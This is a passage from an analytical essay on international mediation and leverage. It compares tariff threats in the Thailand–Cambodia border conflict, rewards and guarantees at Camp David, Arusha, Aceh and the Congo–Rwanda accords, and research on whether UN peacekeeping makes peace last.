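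It is hard to know in advance which interests are vital, as Kuperman's theory requires. Bosnia's Muslims demanded a unitary state throughout the war but eventually gave up that demand, and Kuperman does not count it as a vital interest. If an interest is vital only when a party refuses to concede it, the theory can explain any outcome after the fact. Kuperman argues that mediators should listen to specialists. At the Rwandan talks, one American warned that hardliners would never accept the proposed share of army posts, so vital interests can at least sometimes be identified beforehand.

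It is also hard to know how much of the violence the mediators provoked. Kuperman points out that about 1,500 people had died in Kosovo before the first bombing threat and more than 13,000 had died by the end of the war. But Serbian forces had already been burning villages in the spring of 1998, and Hutu extremists had carried out massacres before the Arusha accords. Both might have gone on to kill many more people without pressure from a mediator. Many people have even drawn the opposite lesson from Srebrenica, that outside powers should have used force much earlier.

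Kuperman also warns that a mediator who rescues the weaker side in one war may encourage the weaker side in another to keep fighting, even if the mediator meets all of Kuperman's conditions. Kosovo's rebels had seen NATO intervene against the Serbs in Bosnia, and they believed it would do so again if they provoked enough retaliation.

### Thailand and Cambodia, 2025 to 2026

The United States used trade as a threat when Thai and Cambodian forces fought along their disputed border from 24 to 28 July 2025. On the third day, President Donald Trump said he would not make a trade deal with either country while they were fighting. Both governments were negotiating with the United States to try to avoid a 36 per cent tariff due to start on 1 August.

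Cambodia had already asked at the United Nations for an unconditional ceasefire, so the threat probably changed its plans less than those of Thailand, which had the stronger army. The two governments agreed to a ceasefire on 28 July at talks in Malaysia, and the United States soon set its tariff on goods from both countries at 19 per cent.

This threat avoided some of the problems with the threats made in Bosnia and Kosovo. It did not require the United States to fight, it applied to both sides, and it helped neither win. It gave them a reason to stop shooting, but it did not settle where the border ran.

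On 26 October, the two prime ministers signed a peace declaration in Kuala Lumpur as Trump and the Malaysian prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, looked on. In November, Thailand suspended the declaration after a landmine wounded Thai soldiers, and the United States responded by suspending trade talks with Thailand. Fighting broke out again on 7 December, according to *Cambodia-Thailand Kuala Lumpur Peace Declaration Marks First Anniversary* (2026), by Cambodia's state news agency, Agence Kampuchea Presse.

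Trade pressure had therefore failed to prevent a second round of fighting less than five months after the first, possibly because both countries had already secured the lower tariff. In July they could avoid a large and imminent cost by stopping the fighting, whereas in November Washington was holding up talks about further improvements. Thai leaders may also have feared looking weak at home more than a delay in those talks.

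The second round ended on 27 December with a joint statement that the two countries reached through their own General Border Committee. Xinhua's *Thai, Cambodian PMs urge peaceful, lasting solutions to border conflict* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Cambodian prime minister, Hun Manet, said this ceasefire was holding but fragile. At the same event, his Thai counterpart, Anutin Charnvirakul, called for trust and good-faith dialogue.

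Thailand and Cambodia still disagree about what they signed. A Thai general said in August 2026 that troops should stay in the positions agreed in December and that Thailand had changed nothing on the ground. Cambodia's information minister, Neth Pheaktra, replied that the statement they had signed was not a boundary treaty and did not allow Thai forces to remain on Cambodian land, according to Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Information Minister* (2026). In Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Cambodia Calls on Thailand to Withdraw Forces and Return Occupied Cambodian Territory* (2026), he said that the two rounds of fighting had displaced about 650,000 Cambodians and that around 20,000 still could not return home safely.

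This quarrel points to a weakness of any threat that demands only an end to the fighting. Such a threat favours the side that holds more of the disputed land when the fighting stops, because that side can comply by staying where it is. Cambodia complains of Thai trenches, barbed wire and shipping containers on land it considers its own. Berita Harian's *Thailand bina tembok sempadan dengan Kemboja selepas pertempuran 2025* (2026) reported that Thailand had also finished the first section of a more permanent barrier, a border wall, in July 2026.

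Thailand sees the situation differently. Its foreign ministry said in October that it was following the December statement and asked Cambodia to stop provoking Thailand in international forums, the Thai news outlet bangkokbiznews reported in 2026. In November, Hun Manet was still urging Thailand to resume jointly surveying and marking the border, according to Utusan Malaysia's *Kemboja desak rundingan penanda sempadan dengan Thailand* (2026).

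Cambodia and Thailand have made more progress at sea, with help from a conciliation commission under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The commission can recommend terms but cannot impose them or punish either country for rejecting them. In late November, the two countries agreed to let it visit the disputed maritime area and formed a joint group of technical experts, according to Xinhua's *Cambodia, Thailand agree to UN commission site visit in maritime boundary talks* (2026). It is too early to call this a success for mediation without leverage, because they have not yet agreed on a maritime boundary and the fighting in 2025 was mainly over land.

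### Trump's claim about tariff threats

On 2 December 2026, Trump wrote on Truth Social that he had settled eight wars, five of them solely by threatening tariffs, according to Haberler's *Trump gümrük tarifeleriyle 8 savaştan 5'inin çözüldüğünü savundu* (2026). RIA Novosti's *Трамп заявил, что урегулировал пять войн благодаря угрозе введения пошлин* (2026) reports that he did not say which five.

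If Thailand and Cambodia are among the five, the claim is partly right. The ceasefire of July 2025 came two days after his threat, and both governments had a lot to lose from a 36 per cent tariff. The threat may well have shortened the fighting and saved lives. But the dispute was not settled, and the two governments were also under other pressure to stop. Malaysia hosted the talks, and Agence Kampuchea Presse reports that Cambodia also thanked China and the other members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian regional association, for supporting the ceasefire.

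Cambodia has also expressed "profound gratitude" to Trump himself. This is limited evidence of what it thinks of his mediation, because a small country whose exports depend on American tariffs has good reason to praise the American president anyway. It may also hope for his help against a stronger neighbour. After a dinner with Trump in November 2026, Hun Manet said the president was willing to keep supporting a peaceful solution, according to The Star's *Cambodian PM Manet shares Trump’s pledge for continued US support* (2026). The same problem affects any history of a powerful mediator that relies on what the weaker parties say in public while they still need the mediator's goodwill.

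A list of successes also leaves out failed threats, so it can't show how often tariff threats end wars. In July 2025, Trump threatened Russia with tariffs of about 100 per cent unless it agreed within 50 days to end its war in Ukraine. More than a year later, Arab News' *Trump heads into midterms short on foreign policy wins* (2026) still counted Ukraine among the unresolved crises.

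## Case histories in which the mediator offered rewards, guarantees or neither

A threat places little burden on a mediator if the parties give in, whereas rewards and guarantees are most burdensome when they succeed, because the mediator must provide the aid and send the troops once the parties have signed. It may have to keep this up for decades, and it is more likely to do so if the agreement also gives it something it wants.

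### Camp David, 1978

Israel captured Egypt's Sinai peninsula in 1967 and built settlements and air bases there. In September 1978, Carter spent 13 days with Sadat and Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, at Camp David, the American presidential retreat. Sadat and Begin got on so badly that Carter kept them apart for most of the talks and carried American drafts between them, more than 20 in all. Egypt cared most about owning Sinai, and Israel cared most about keeping the Egyptian army away from its border. The two sides agreed that Israel would return all of Sinai and Egypt would keep most of it nearly free of Egyptian troops.

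Carter applied pressure as well as drafting proposals. When Sadat packed his bags on the eleventh day, Carter told him that leaving would end the relationship between the United States and Egypt, and Sadat stayed.

The rewards came mainly with the peace treaty of March 1979. The United States promised an extra $4.8 billion in aid and loans, $3 billion of it for Israel and the rest for Egypt. Part of the money helped pay for two new air bases in the Negev desert to replace those Israel was giving up in Sinai. The United States also guaranteed Israel's oil supply, because Israel was giving up oil wells. When the Soviet Union opposed a UN force for Sinai, the United States organised a separate observer force, which has been there since 1982 and includes American soldiers.

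In return for its aid, the United States wanted a treaty that would keep Egypt's army, the largest in the Arab world, out of the next war and tie Egypt to the United States. Egypt had been the Soviet Union's most important Arab ally until Sadat changed sides, and the 1973 war had brought the superpowers close to a confrontation. Later presidents wanted the same things, so the aid continued after Carter lost office.

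Egypt and Israel have not gone to war since they signed their peace treaty in 1979. The treaty survived Sadat's assassination in 1981, Israel's invasion of Lebanon in 1982 and the election of an Islamist president in Egypt in 2012. American aid to Egypt never stopped, so nobody can observe what would have happened without it, but the aid has shrunk. Military aid has stayed at about $1.3 billion a year since the late 1980s, while inflation has removed more than half of its value, and economic aid has fallen to a small fraction of its former level. Egypt kept the treaty even when the United States withheld part of the military aid for about a year and a half after Egypt's army overthrew the president in 2013.

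This suggests that the aid mattered most at the beginning, when Israel had to bear the cost of withdrawing and Sadat had to show Egyptians some benefit from peace. If the two countries went to war now, Egypt would risk losing Sinai again and Israel would have to defend another front. The evidence is not conclusive, because the 2013 suspension was partial and Egypt's generals could expect it to end. The generals also receive most of the remaining aid and would have a large say in any decision to go to war, so the money may matter more than its size suggests.

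The Palestinians were not represented at Camp David. In 1975, the United States had promised Israel not to negotiate with the Palestine Liberation Organization until it accepted Israel's right to exist. Syria and Jordan, which had also lost territory to Israel in 1967, were absent too. Yet one of the two documents that Sadat and Begin signed dealt with the West Bank and Gaza, whose inhabitants were mostly Palestinian. It proposed an elected Palestinian authority with limited powers for five years, during which negotiators would settle the territories' future.

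Palestinian leaders and Jordan rejected the plan. Egypt and Israel went on discussing Palestinian autonomy without any Palestinians until the talks broke down in 1982. Carter believed Begin had promised to build no new settlements during these talks, while Begin said he had agreed to stop for only three months. Sadat had wanted the document as proof that he had not abandoned the Palestinians, but he did not make the return of Sinai depend on it. The part of Camp David that lasted was the agreement between Egypt and Israel, which had both taken part in the negotiations and received something for signing.

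### Arusha, 1993

In Rwanda, the mediators promised a guarantee and largely failed to provide it. Tanzania, which had little leverage of its own, hosted the talks in Arusha between the government and the rebel Rwandan Patriotic Front. Foreign donors applied the pressure to share power, and the parties expected the United Nations to send troops to protect them while they merged their armies.

Under the accords, a transitional government was to take office within 37 days. The UN Security Council took two months just to approve a peacekeeping force, and did so in the same week that 18 American soldiers died in a battle in Somalia, which made governments wary of another African mission. The force's Canadian commander, Roméo Dallaire, had asked for considerably more troops than he got. In January 1994, an informant warned the peacekeepers that extremists planned to kill Belgian soldiers so that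 Belgium would withdraw its troops. On the first day of the genocide, Rwandan soldiers murdered ten Belgians, and Belgium withdrew. Two weeks later, the Security Council voted to cut the force to 270.

A weak guarantee can be worse than none because it encourages the people it is meant to protect to stay where they are and disarm, while anyone who wants to wreck the agreement can see that killing a few guarantors would be enough.

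Kuperman blames the terms of the accords for much of what followed, while Beardsley stresses the mediators' failure to follow through. Beardsley adds that the militias were intentionally left out of the peace process, and that the war before the accords threatened civilians far less than the genocide did. He concludes that the humanitarian case for so much pressure was weak. This judgement benefits from hindsight, since the fighting had already driven close to a million people from their homes by early 1993.

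It is also unclear whether including the extremists would have helped. The accords gave the president's party 5 of the 21 cabinet posts, the same number as the rebels, and gave none to the most extreme Hutu party. Some Western diplomats thought that party would be less dangerous inside the government, but the rebels refused to serve with it. Cabinet posts might have given its leaders something to lose, or more means to prepare the killing.

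Another explanation for the collapse lies in neighbouring Burundi, where Tutsi officers murdered the first elected Hutu president in October 1993. Many Hutu politicians in Rwanda who had supported power sharing took this as proof that a Tutsi-led army would never accept it, and their parties split. The murder hardened opinion against the accords after the mediators had finished their work, so the terms and the weak force do not fully explain the collapse. The people who planned and carried out the genocide were responsible for it. The narrower charge against the mediators is that they threatened those people's hold on power and left their victims almost undefended.

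Most of the outside governments wanted little from Rwanda, which was poor and had few resources they needed. France was an exception, because it had armed and trained the government's forces. Because the others wanted so little, they were less likely to distort the terms for their own benefit, but they also lost little by leaving.

### Congo and Rwanda, 2025

The United States had much more to gain from its mediation between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The dispute goes back partly to the Rwandan genocide, after which many of the killers fled into eastern Congo. The FDLR, a militia linked to them, still operates there. Rwanda says it must defend itself against the FDLR, but Congo says Rwanda uses this as an excuse to back another armed group, the M23, which captured the eastern cities of Goma and Bukavu in early 2025.

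The foreign ministers of Congo and Rwanda signed the *Peace Agreement* (2025) in Washington on 27 June. Congo agreed to "neutralize" the FDLR while Rwanda withdrew its forces, which the text calls lifting its "defensive measures". Both promised to stop supporting armed groups. The agreement incorporated an October 2024 plan that the two countries had already worked out in talks led by Angola, so the main American contribution was to get them to sign.

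The M23 was not a party to the agreement, which left its dispute with Congo to separate talks that Qatar was mediating in Doha. Since Rwanda denies backing the M23, it could promise to end all such support and then claim to have kept its word while the M23 went on fighting.

The United States signed only as a witness. It sits with Qatar and the African Union on a committee that hears complaints about violations, but the agreement frees the committee's outside members from any obligations. Either country that is party to the agreement can leave it on six months' notice.

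On 4 December 2025, the two presidents reaffirmed these commitments in Washington. Their *Joint Declaration* (2025) gave the name Washington Accords to the peace agreement, an earlier statement of principles and a plan for economic cooperation. The same day, Congo and the United States concluded the *Strategic Partnership Agreement*, under which Congo must list mining assets and give American investors the first chance to make an offer for them. Eligible Congolese investors and those from other approved countries must wait while the Americans take up to nine months to propose a project and negotiate.

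Within days, the M23 captured Uvira, a city on the border with Burundi. The group withdrew in January 2026. The political analyst Christian-Géraud Neema (2026) told the US Congress that sustained American pressure had caused the withdrawal, and that Washington had enough leverage to influence events on the ground. In March, the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Rwanda Officials, Condemns Blatant Violations of Washington Peace Accords* announced sanctions on Rwanda's army and four senior officers. The Treasury accused Rwanda of having thousands of troops in eastern Congo and demanded that they leave immediately.

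Neither Congo nor Rwanda carried out most of its commitments under the peace agreement. According to allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026), a report from the Congolese station Radio Okapi, a mid-July deadline for Rwandan troops to leave Congo passed without result, and Rwanda still denied having any there. The report cites a monitoring project that put compliance with the agreement at 33.3 per cent at the end of October, down from 35 per cent in July. Congo had carried out 30.8 per cent of its commitments and Rwanda 29.5 per cent, which made it hard for either to blame only the other.

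In August, the talks with the M23 produced a roadmap that included a system for monitoring ceasefire violations, but allAfrica's *DR Congo and M23 Rebels Agree on Peace Roadmap* (2026) noted continuing disagreements over sanctions, detainees and political reforms. In October, a new alliance led by Congo's former president Joseph Kabila replaced the M23's political alliance. Xinhua's *Civilians flee as rebels advance toward eastern DR Congo's strategic city* (2026) reported that by 30 November M23 fighters were again advancing on Uvira and thousands of civilians were fleeing. American pressure had helped get the rebels out of the city once, but they could still return.

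### Did the minerals crowd out the peace?

Some critics think the United States cared more about the mines than about the war. Eickhoff, Badi and Bauma discuss this in the October 2026 podcast *Chances and risks of US Deal-Making in Africa*. Eickhoff accepts that mediators have always had interests, but argues that for the current American government peace has become almost incidental to its other deals. Public Citizen, an American advocacy group, and three allied organisations made a similar case to Congress. Public Citizen's *Critical Minerals and Contested Sovereignty* (2026) points out that the partnership agreement places many binding duties on Congo, while the United States often only "intends to" help.

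That agreement's security terms support the criticism. Congo "shall grant" American investors the first offer on its reserved mining assets, but the two governments commit only to exploring security cooperation and a possible further memorandum. Onesphore Sematumba, a Congolese analyst at the International Crisis Group, goes further, calling the peace agreement "a text that was imposed by the Americans". He thinks neither side was truly convinced by it, according to ABC News' *Congo's rebel violence rages on* (2026).

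Rwandan critics see bias as well as self-interest in American mediation. In allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), an article from the Kigali newspaper The New Times, the analyst Albert Rudatsimburwa complains that Washington punished Rwanda without putting similar pressure on Congo to deal with the FDLR. Another analyst, Jean-Baptiste Gasominari, argues that American economic interests in Congo compromised the United States as a mediator. The newspaper mostly presents Rwanda's side, and a mediator that punishes the more serious violation is not necessarily biased. But Rwanda has reason to wonder whether Washington would punish Congo, which has just promised the United States first choice of its mines.

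The opposite view is that the minerals keep the United States involved. In a July 2026 article for the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, Neema writes that Congo's leaders see access to minerals as the way to get American support against their enemies. The sanctions on Rwanda's army give them some reason to think so. Nobody imposed comparable penalties on those who obstructed the Arusha accords in the months before the genocide.

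Most of the security terms came from the talks led by Angola, so the critics are probably wrong if they mean that the minerals made those terms worse. They have a stronger case about where the United States directed its effort. The Congolese analyst Alex Mvuka told The New Times that the United States had concentrated its influence on its own process and given too little attention to the talks in Doha, where the M23 was a party.

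Interests may not keep a mediator engaged if it can pursue them without peace. Much of Congo's copper and cobalt lies in the south-east, far from the fighting around Goma and Uvira, and companies can mine it while the eastern war continues. Neema observes that investors and Washington adapted to that war long ago. He worries more about a crisis in the capital. President Félix Tshisekedi has claimed that the partnership agreement requires changes to the constitution, and his allies want to use such changes to let him run for a third term. Neema finds no such requirement in the agreement. The United States has not contradicted Tshisekedi, and a mediator that depends on a government for minerals has a reason to keep quiet about how that government stays in power.

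### What the mediator takes out of the deal

The dam dispute shows how a mediator's self-interest can make an agreement more fragile. An agreement is worth 100 million a year to the two small states together, and each expects 40 million a year without one. Suppose they cannot agree without the great power's help, and it asks for cheap electricity for its mines as part of the settlement. If it takes more than 20 million a year, at least one state would do better by continuing the quarrel.

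If the great power takes 16 million and the states share the rest equally, each gets 42 million. Each then gains only 2 million from keeping the agreement, compared with 10 million if the great power had taken nothing. A new government that thinks it could get 43 million by reopening the dispute will do so.

By threatening each state with a 15 million tariff, the mediating great power could take as much as 50 million and leave each state with 25 million. Without the threat, the states could refuse any deal that made them worse off than continuing the quarrel. The threat lets the mediator profit from a settlement that leaves both states poorer than they were before it intervened.

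The electricity also gives the great power a reason to protect the agreement. If it stood to lose 16 million a year when the turbines stopped, it might pay for engineers, inspectors or even troops to keep them running. Its self-interest therefore weakens the parties' reasons to comply but strengthens its own reason to make them comply. It has that stronger reason only if it loses its share when the peace fails. American investors in a copper mine in southern Congo may lose nothing when Uvira falls. They would have more at stake in a mine near the fighting, such as the coltan mine at Rubaya, which the M23 seized in 2024.

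American interests at Camp David depended more on the peace. Another war between Egypt and Israel would have destroyed most of what the United States hoped to gain from the treaty, so it had a strong reason to keep paying.

### Aceh, 2005

In the Indonesian province of Aceh, the mediator had almost no means of rewarding or threatening either side. The Free Aceh Movement had been fighting for independence since 1976. Martti Ahtisaari, the former Finnish president who had helped take NATO's terms to Milošević, now ran a small private organisation, the Crisis Management Initiative. He brought the movement and the Indonesian government together in Helsinki for five rounds of talks between January and July 2005, and they signed an agreement in August.

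The rebels gave up independence and their weapons. In return, Indonesia offered an amnesty, let them form a local political party, withdrew the troops it had brought in from elsewhere and promised the province 70 per cent of the revenue from its natural resources. Ahtisaari had insisted from the start that the talks would cover only self-government within Indonesia, and was willing to end them if the rebels held out for independence. Like Annan in Kenya, he could threaten to leave, but the threat would have had little effect if the parties had not wanted a settlement.

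Both the Indonesian government and the rebels in Aceh had reasons to want a settlement. In May 2003, Indonesia had declared martial law in Aceh and begun an offensive that drove the rebels out of many towns and villages and into the hills. The rebels had little prospect of winning, although the army had failed to eliminate them in almost three decades. A new Indonesian government that took office in October 2004 preferred to negotiate and had already been in contact with them.

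On 26 December 2004, the Indian Ocean tsunami killed around 170,000 people in Aceh. The rebels declared a ceasefire, and Indonesia opened the province to foreign aid workers. Donors promised billions of dollars for reconstruction, which would be much easier to spend in peacetime. The money gave both sides a reward for peace that Ahtisaari did not have to provide. But the two sides had agreed to meet before the tsunami, so the disaster probably made the talks more urgent but did not start them.

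Two comparisons help separate these causes. The Henry Dunant Centre, a private organisation in Geneva with as little leverage as Ahtisaari's, mediated a ceasefire in Aceh in December 2002 that collapsed within six months, so a weak mediator was not enough to secure peace. The tsunami also devastated Sri Lanka, where Norway was mediating, but full-scale war returned there in 2006, so a weak mediator and a disaster together were not enough either. The military balance probably made an important difference, because the Tamil Tigers still controlled territory and had their own navy, while the rebels in Aceh were losing.

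Beardsley treats Aceh as a case in which the mediator suited the conflict. He argues that a mediator without leverage can do well if the parties are already looking for a settlement, but will struggle to make them want one. Ahtisaari deserves credit for finding terms that both parties could accept, which the earlier mediators had not managed. Aceh is not evidence that he could have done the same in Bosnia in 1993.

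Ahtisaari had no stake in who governed Aceh or how much oil revenue it kept. He did stand to improve his reputation, and he won the 2008 Nobel Peace Prize partly for this work. A mediator who cares about reputation may push for a quick signature, but also has some reason to want the agreement to last.

### What kept the parties to their word

The agreements on Sinai and Aceh let each side see the other comply before it gave up everything. Israel left most of Sinai by January 1980, the two countries then exchanged ambassadors, and Israel left the rest in 1982. In Aceh, the rebels handed in 840 weapons in four stages in late 2005 while Indonesia withdrew about 30,000 soldiers and police. About 200 unarmed monitors from Europe and South-East Asia checked each stage. A side that cheated at the first stage would have gained little and lost everything the other still had to deliver.

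The monitors left Aceh in December 2006. That month, a former rebel, Irwandi Yusuf, won the election for governor. The rebels' leaders now had offices and revenue that they would lose by going back to war, and Indonesia no longer faced an armed independence movement. The truth commission that Indonesia had promised started work only in 2016, but neither side returned to fighting over the delay.

Rwanda's parties never reached this point. The transitional government they had agreed on at Arusha did not take office, and they never merged their armies, so opponents of the accords had gained nothing from the accords that they could lose. Congo and Rwanda have a plan to act in phases, but at the end of October 2026 they had still not approved the operational details, so each can keep waiting for the other to move first.

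Continued outside pressure does not by itself explain the difference between these cases. In Aceh, the peace held after the monitors left, while in Congo the United States stayed involved and imposed sanctions but got little compliance. Camp David is harder to judge because the treaty and the aid have continued together. Carrying out an agreement in stages may not explain the difference either, since parties that want an agreement are more likely to carry out its first steps.

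The wars also differed in how many parties had to comply. Egypt and Israel each controlled their own army, and the Free Aceh Movement's leaders could get their fighters to disarm. More than 100 armed groups operate in eastern Congo, so even if both governments kept their promises, some of the fighting would probably continue.

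## UN peacekeeping as lasting outside pressure

A mediator's influence tends to fade after the parties sign, but peacekeepers can stay for years. Their record therefore offers evidence on whether peace lasts longer when outside pressure does. Peacekeepers make it more dangerous or more expensive to break an agreement, whereas a tariff threat punishes a state for refusing one. Because these peacekeepers come only if the two sides sign, they do not change either side's outside option.

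### The danger of disarming

Between 1940 and 1990, 55 per cent of wars between states ended in a negotiated settlement, compared with 20 per cent of civil wars. The political scientist Barbara Walter argues in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997) that the terms of a settlement are rarely the obstacle. Of the 41 civil wars she studied, 17 reached formal talks, and the parties drafted at least a ceasefire in all but one of these.

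A government and rebels who make peace have to merge or disband their armies, whereas two states can keep theirs. A side that disarms can lose everything if its opponent cheats. Suppose rebels value fighting on at 0.4 and the share of power a settlement offers them at 0.5. If they see a 30 per cent chance that the government will attack and destroy them once they have disarmed, the settlement is worth only 0.35 to them, so they refuse it even though they prefer its terms to war. If foreign troops cut that risk to 10 per cent, the settlement is worth 0.45 and the rebels sign.

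Disarming in stages only postpones this danger, because at some stage a side can no longer defend itself. Walter thinks even a plan that is 95 per cent safe may be unacceptable to people who face annihilation if it fails.

The parties also have to believe the guarantor. Walter thinks a credible guarantor needs its own interest in the country, enough force to punish either side, and a way to show its resolve. After the Rhodesian negotiations of 1979, Britain stationed Commonwealth soldiers in the camps where the guerrillas assembled. The guerrilla leader Robert Mugabe called this "really vital", because it kept the Rhodesian army from attacking the camps.

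In Walter's data, all six civil wars with an outside guarantee ended in a settlement that lasted at least five years. Only 2 of the 35 wars without a guarantee did, or 2 of the 11 that reached formal talks. Those two were Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970, where the parties had no organised armies of their own to disband.

The perfect record probably overstates the effect of guarantees. Foreign powers may prefer to guarantee settlements that already look likely to hold. Walter also counted very large foreign forces as a guarantee if they brought peace, so some of the success is built into the definition. She counts Lebanon in 1976, where Syria sent 30,000 troops, as one of her six successes, but most histories date the Lebanese civil war from 1975 to 1990.

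The guarantee did not always have to be strong. In Sudan in 1972, the rebels accepted little more than the Ethiopian emperor's promise of protection, but the treaty gave them detailed rights to govern their own region. Walter found that weak guarantees accompanied treaties that left each side with considerable power. In *Committing to Peace*, she argues that parties carry out their settlements when they have both outside protection while they disarm and a guaranteed share of the first postwar government. The Arusha Accords promised Rwanda's parties a share of government, but the outside protection was late and weak.

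### Consent, impartiality and force

The UN usually cannot offer the kind of guarantee Walter describes. According to UN Peacekeeping's *Principles of peacekeeping*, UN missions need the consent of the main parties, must be impartial, and may use force only in self-defence or in defence of their mandate. The UN warns that a mission without consent may become a party to the conflict. An impartial mission can still act against whoever breaks the agreement.

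The Security Council determines what counts as defending the mandate by deciding what to put in it. Since 1999, the Council has regularly authorised peacekeepers to use force to protect civilians. In 2013, it went further and sent a brigade to eastern Congo to "neutralize" armed groups. The brigade helped the Congolese army defeat the M23 that year, although the group later returned.

These robust mandates strain all three principles. A mission that fights beside the government will struggle to convince the rebels that it is impartial, and they may withdraw any consent they gave. If government soldiers attack civilians, the mission has to confront the government whose permission it needs to stay.

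The government's consent lets a mission enter the country legally, but whether its soldiers can move around safely depends largely on the consent of the armed groups.

In September 1999, militias backed by Indonesia's army were killing people and burning property across East Timor, which had just voted for independence. After other governments threatened Indonesia's access to international loans, its president agreed to admit an Australian-led force, which the UN then authorised. The force didn't need the militias' separate consent, because they depended on the army, and it met little resistance. Pressure on a government works less well when the government doesn't control the armed groups. Even a government that controls them can admit a mission under pressure and then obstruct it by delaying visas or grounding the mission's aircraft.

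### Measuring whether peace lasts longer

*Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?* (Fortna, 2004) examined 115 periods of peace during or after civil wars since the Second World War. At first sight, peacekeepers made almost no difference, as war resumed in 42 per cent of the periods without them and 39 per cent of those with them. Periods with UN missions had a slightly worse record than those without.

Fortna compares peacekeeping to medicine, where the sickest patients get the most treatment. The UN has rarely sent peacekeepers after one side won outright, and peace tends to be more stable after such victories. Among wars that ended after the Cold War without a winner, fighting resumed in 8 of the 16 without UN peacekeepers and 8 of the 23 with them.

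Fortna used a statistical model to compare the risk of renewed war with and without peacekeepers in cases with similar recorded characteristics, such as the number of deaths, the length of the war, the country's wealth and the size of its army. The table shows how much lower she estimated the risk to be with peacekeepers after the Cold War.

| Type of mission | While peacekeepers were present | Including the years after they left |
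|---|---|---|
| Any peacekeepers | 68% lower | 84% lower |
| Unarmed observers | 81% lower | 94% lower |
| Lightly armed troops | 86% lower | 83% lower |
| Troops plus civilian staff for elections, policing and similar work | 53% lower | 84% lower |
| Enforcement missions, which may not need consent | 43% lower | 73% lower |

These figures are imprecise because they come from only 51 cases. The standard error for the 68 per cent figure is consistent with a reduction of anywhere from about 4 to 89 per cent, and the estimates for individual types of mission are even less precise.

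The model also cannot adjust for information missing from the data. Fortna thinks her data leave out many ceasefires that collapsed quickly with no peacekeepers there to notice, which would make peacekeeping look less effective than it is. But parties that agree to admit peacekeepers may already want peace more than parties that refuse, which would make it look more effective than it is. This possible difference in willingness makes it hard to compare consent-based missions with enforcement missions. Enforcement missions also went only to wars with at least three factions, so their weaker results do not show that force made peace less stable.

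Fortna recorded the type of mission but not its size. Lisa Hultman, Jacob Kathman and Megan Shannon collected data on the numbers of troops, police and observers. *UN Peacekeeping and Violence in Civil Wars* reports their finding that missions with enough of the right personnel reduce violence against civilians. Their 2013 study of African civil wars estimated that armed groups and governments would kill about 106 civilians a month in a typical war with no UN troops, and fewer than 2 with 8,000 troops. *United Nations peacekeeping dynamics and the duration of post-civil conflict peace* (2016) found that larger numbers of troops also made a return to war less likely.

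Unarmed observers did not protect civilians in the 2013 study, although observer missions had some of Fortna's best results. This is probably because the UN sends observers alone when it expects the parties to behave. Observers can then report small violations before they grow, but they can do little to stop an army determined to kill.

The UN also tends to send more troops to more dangerous places, which should make large missions look ineffective. The results of Hultman and colleagues are therefore more impressive, unless the UN waits for violence to subside before it deploys.

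### Peacekeepers and the negotiations

A mediator can offer peacekeepers as part of a settlement. The political scientist Lise Howard told UN News, in *Does UN Peacekeeping work?* (2022), that the promise of peacekeepers makes an agreement more likely. Kathman and Michelle Benson studied missions that deploy during civil wars and found that the wars reach a negotiated end sooner when the UN sends large numbers of troops (University at Buffalo, *Robust UN troop levels required to quickly bring civil wars to peaceful resolutions*, 2019).

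Others doubt that peacekeepers help mediators. *Peacekeeping: A Barrier to Durable Peace?*, an article in the Yale Journal of International Affairs, describes the hope that they do as "wishful thinking". By stopping the fighting, peacekeepers may remove the suffering that would have pushed the parties to settle. UN troops arrived in Cyprus in 1964, and sixty years later the Greek and Turkish Cypriots still had no settlement.

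Kathman and Benson's result suggests one way to reconcile these views. A small force may reduce the fighting to a level that both sides can tolerate, while a large one may convince them that they cannot win. Even a frozen conflict like the one in Cyprus can be far better than a war. Whether it counts as a failure depends on whether the goal is a settlement or an end to the killing.

### Persuasion, inducement and coercion

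Walter, Howard and Fortna argue in *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace* (2020) that researchers should now focus on how, when and why peacekeeping works, though they have disagreed about the answer. In *The Means of Power in UN Peacekeeping* (2016), Howard dismissed as "nonsense" the idea that peacekeepers provide security guarantees, because peacekeepers have permission to use force but lack the means.

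In her 2019 book *Power in Peacekeeping*, Lise Morjé Howard distinguishes three forms of power. Peacekeepers persuade people with words and by example, induce cooperation with money, jobs and services, and coerce with anything from arrests to armed attack. Howard studied one mission for each form. According to Ruffa (2020), in *Book Review of Lise Morjé Howard, Power in Peacekeeping*, persuasion worked in Namibia and inducement worked in Lebanon. In the Central African Republic, deterrence, surveillance and arrests helped, but offensive force did not.

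In 1989 and 1990, the UN oversaw Namibia's transition from South African rule. Its staff explained to people who had never voted what it meant to choose their own leaders. The election went ahead, and Namibia has stayed at peace. In southern Lebanon, peacekeepers patrolled on foot, talked to local leaders, opened clinics and employed many residents. Howard told UN News that people there cooperated because they saw advantages in the mission, not because they feared it.

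By Howard's count, two-thirds of the UN peacekeeping missions completed since the end of the Cold War carried out their mandates and left the country no longer at war. This count excludes missions that never finish. In 2016, Howard noted that no mission had fully implemented its mandate since 2005, although those in Côte d'Ivoire and Liberia later did.

Conditional rewards may explain some of this success. In *How Does International Intervention Work to Secure Peace Settlements After Civil Conflicts?*, Matanock and Lichtenheld (2022) studied UN missions between 1989 and 2012 and recorded whether each one tied political, economic or legal benefits to the parties' compliance. In Mozambique, for example, a UN fund helped the rebel movement Renamo become a political party, which gave its leaders a reason to keep cooperating. Missions that used such incentives had a lower risk of renewed war,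 whether or not they also had permission to use military force. Matanock and Lichtenheld conclude that military coercion was neither common nor necessary.

This is evidence that peace can last without much force, but not that it can last without leverage. A mission that withholds money from a party that breaks its promises is using leverage, just as the mediators who withheld aid did. Howard's categories raise a similar problem. Ruffa notes that "inducement" includes sanctions and market restrictions as well as clinics and jobs, and many people would call a sanction coercive even if no soldier enforces it.

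### Force in the background

Persuasion may also work because someone else can use force. On 1 April 1989, the day the UN began its work in Namibia, hundreds of armed independence fighters crossed the border from Angola. The UN had few troops in place, and its representative, Martti Ahtisaari, agreed to let South African forces leave their bases to stop the fighters. Those forces killed about 300 of them in just over a week. Persuasion later helped make the election work, but it had not been enough to contain this crisis.

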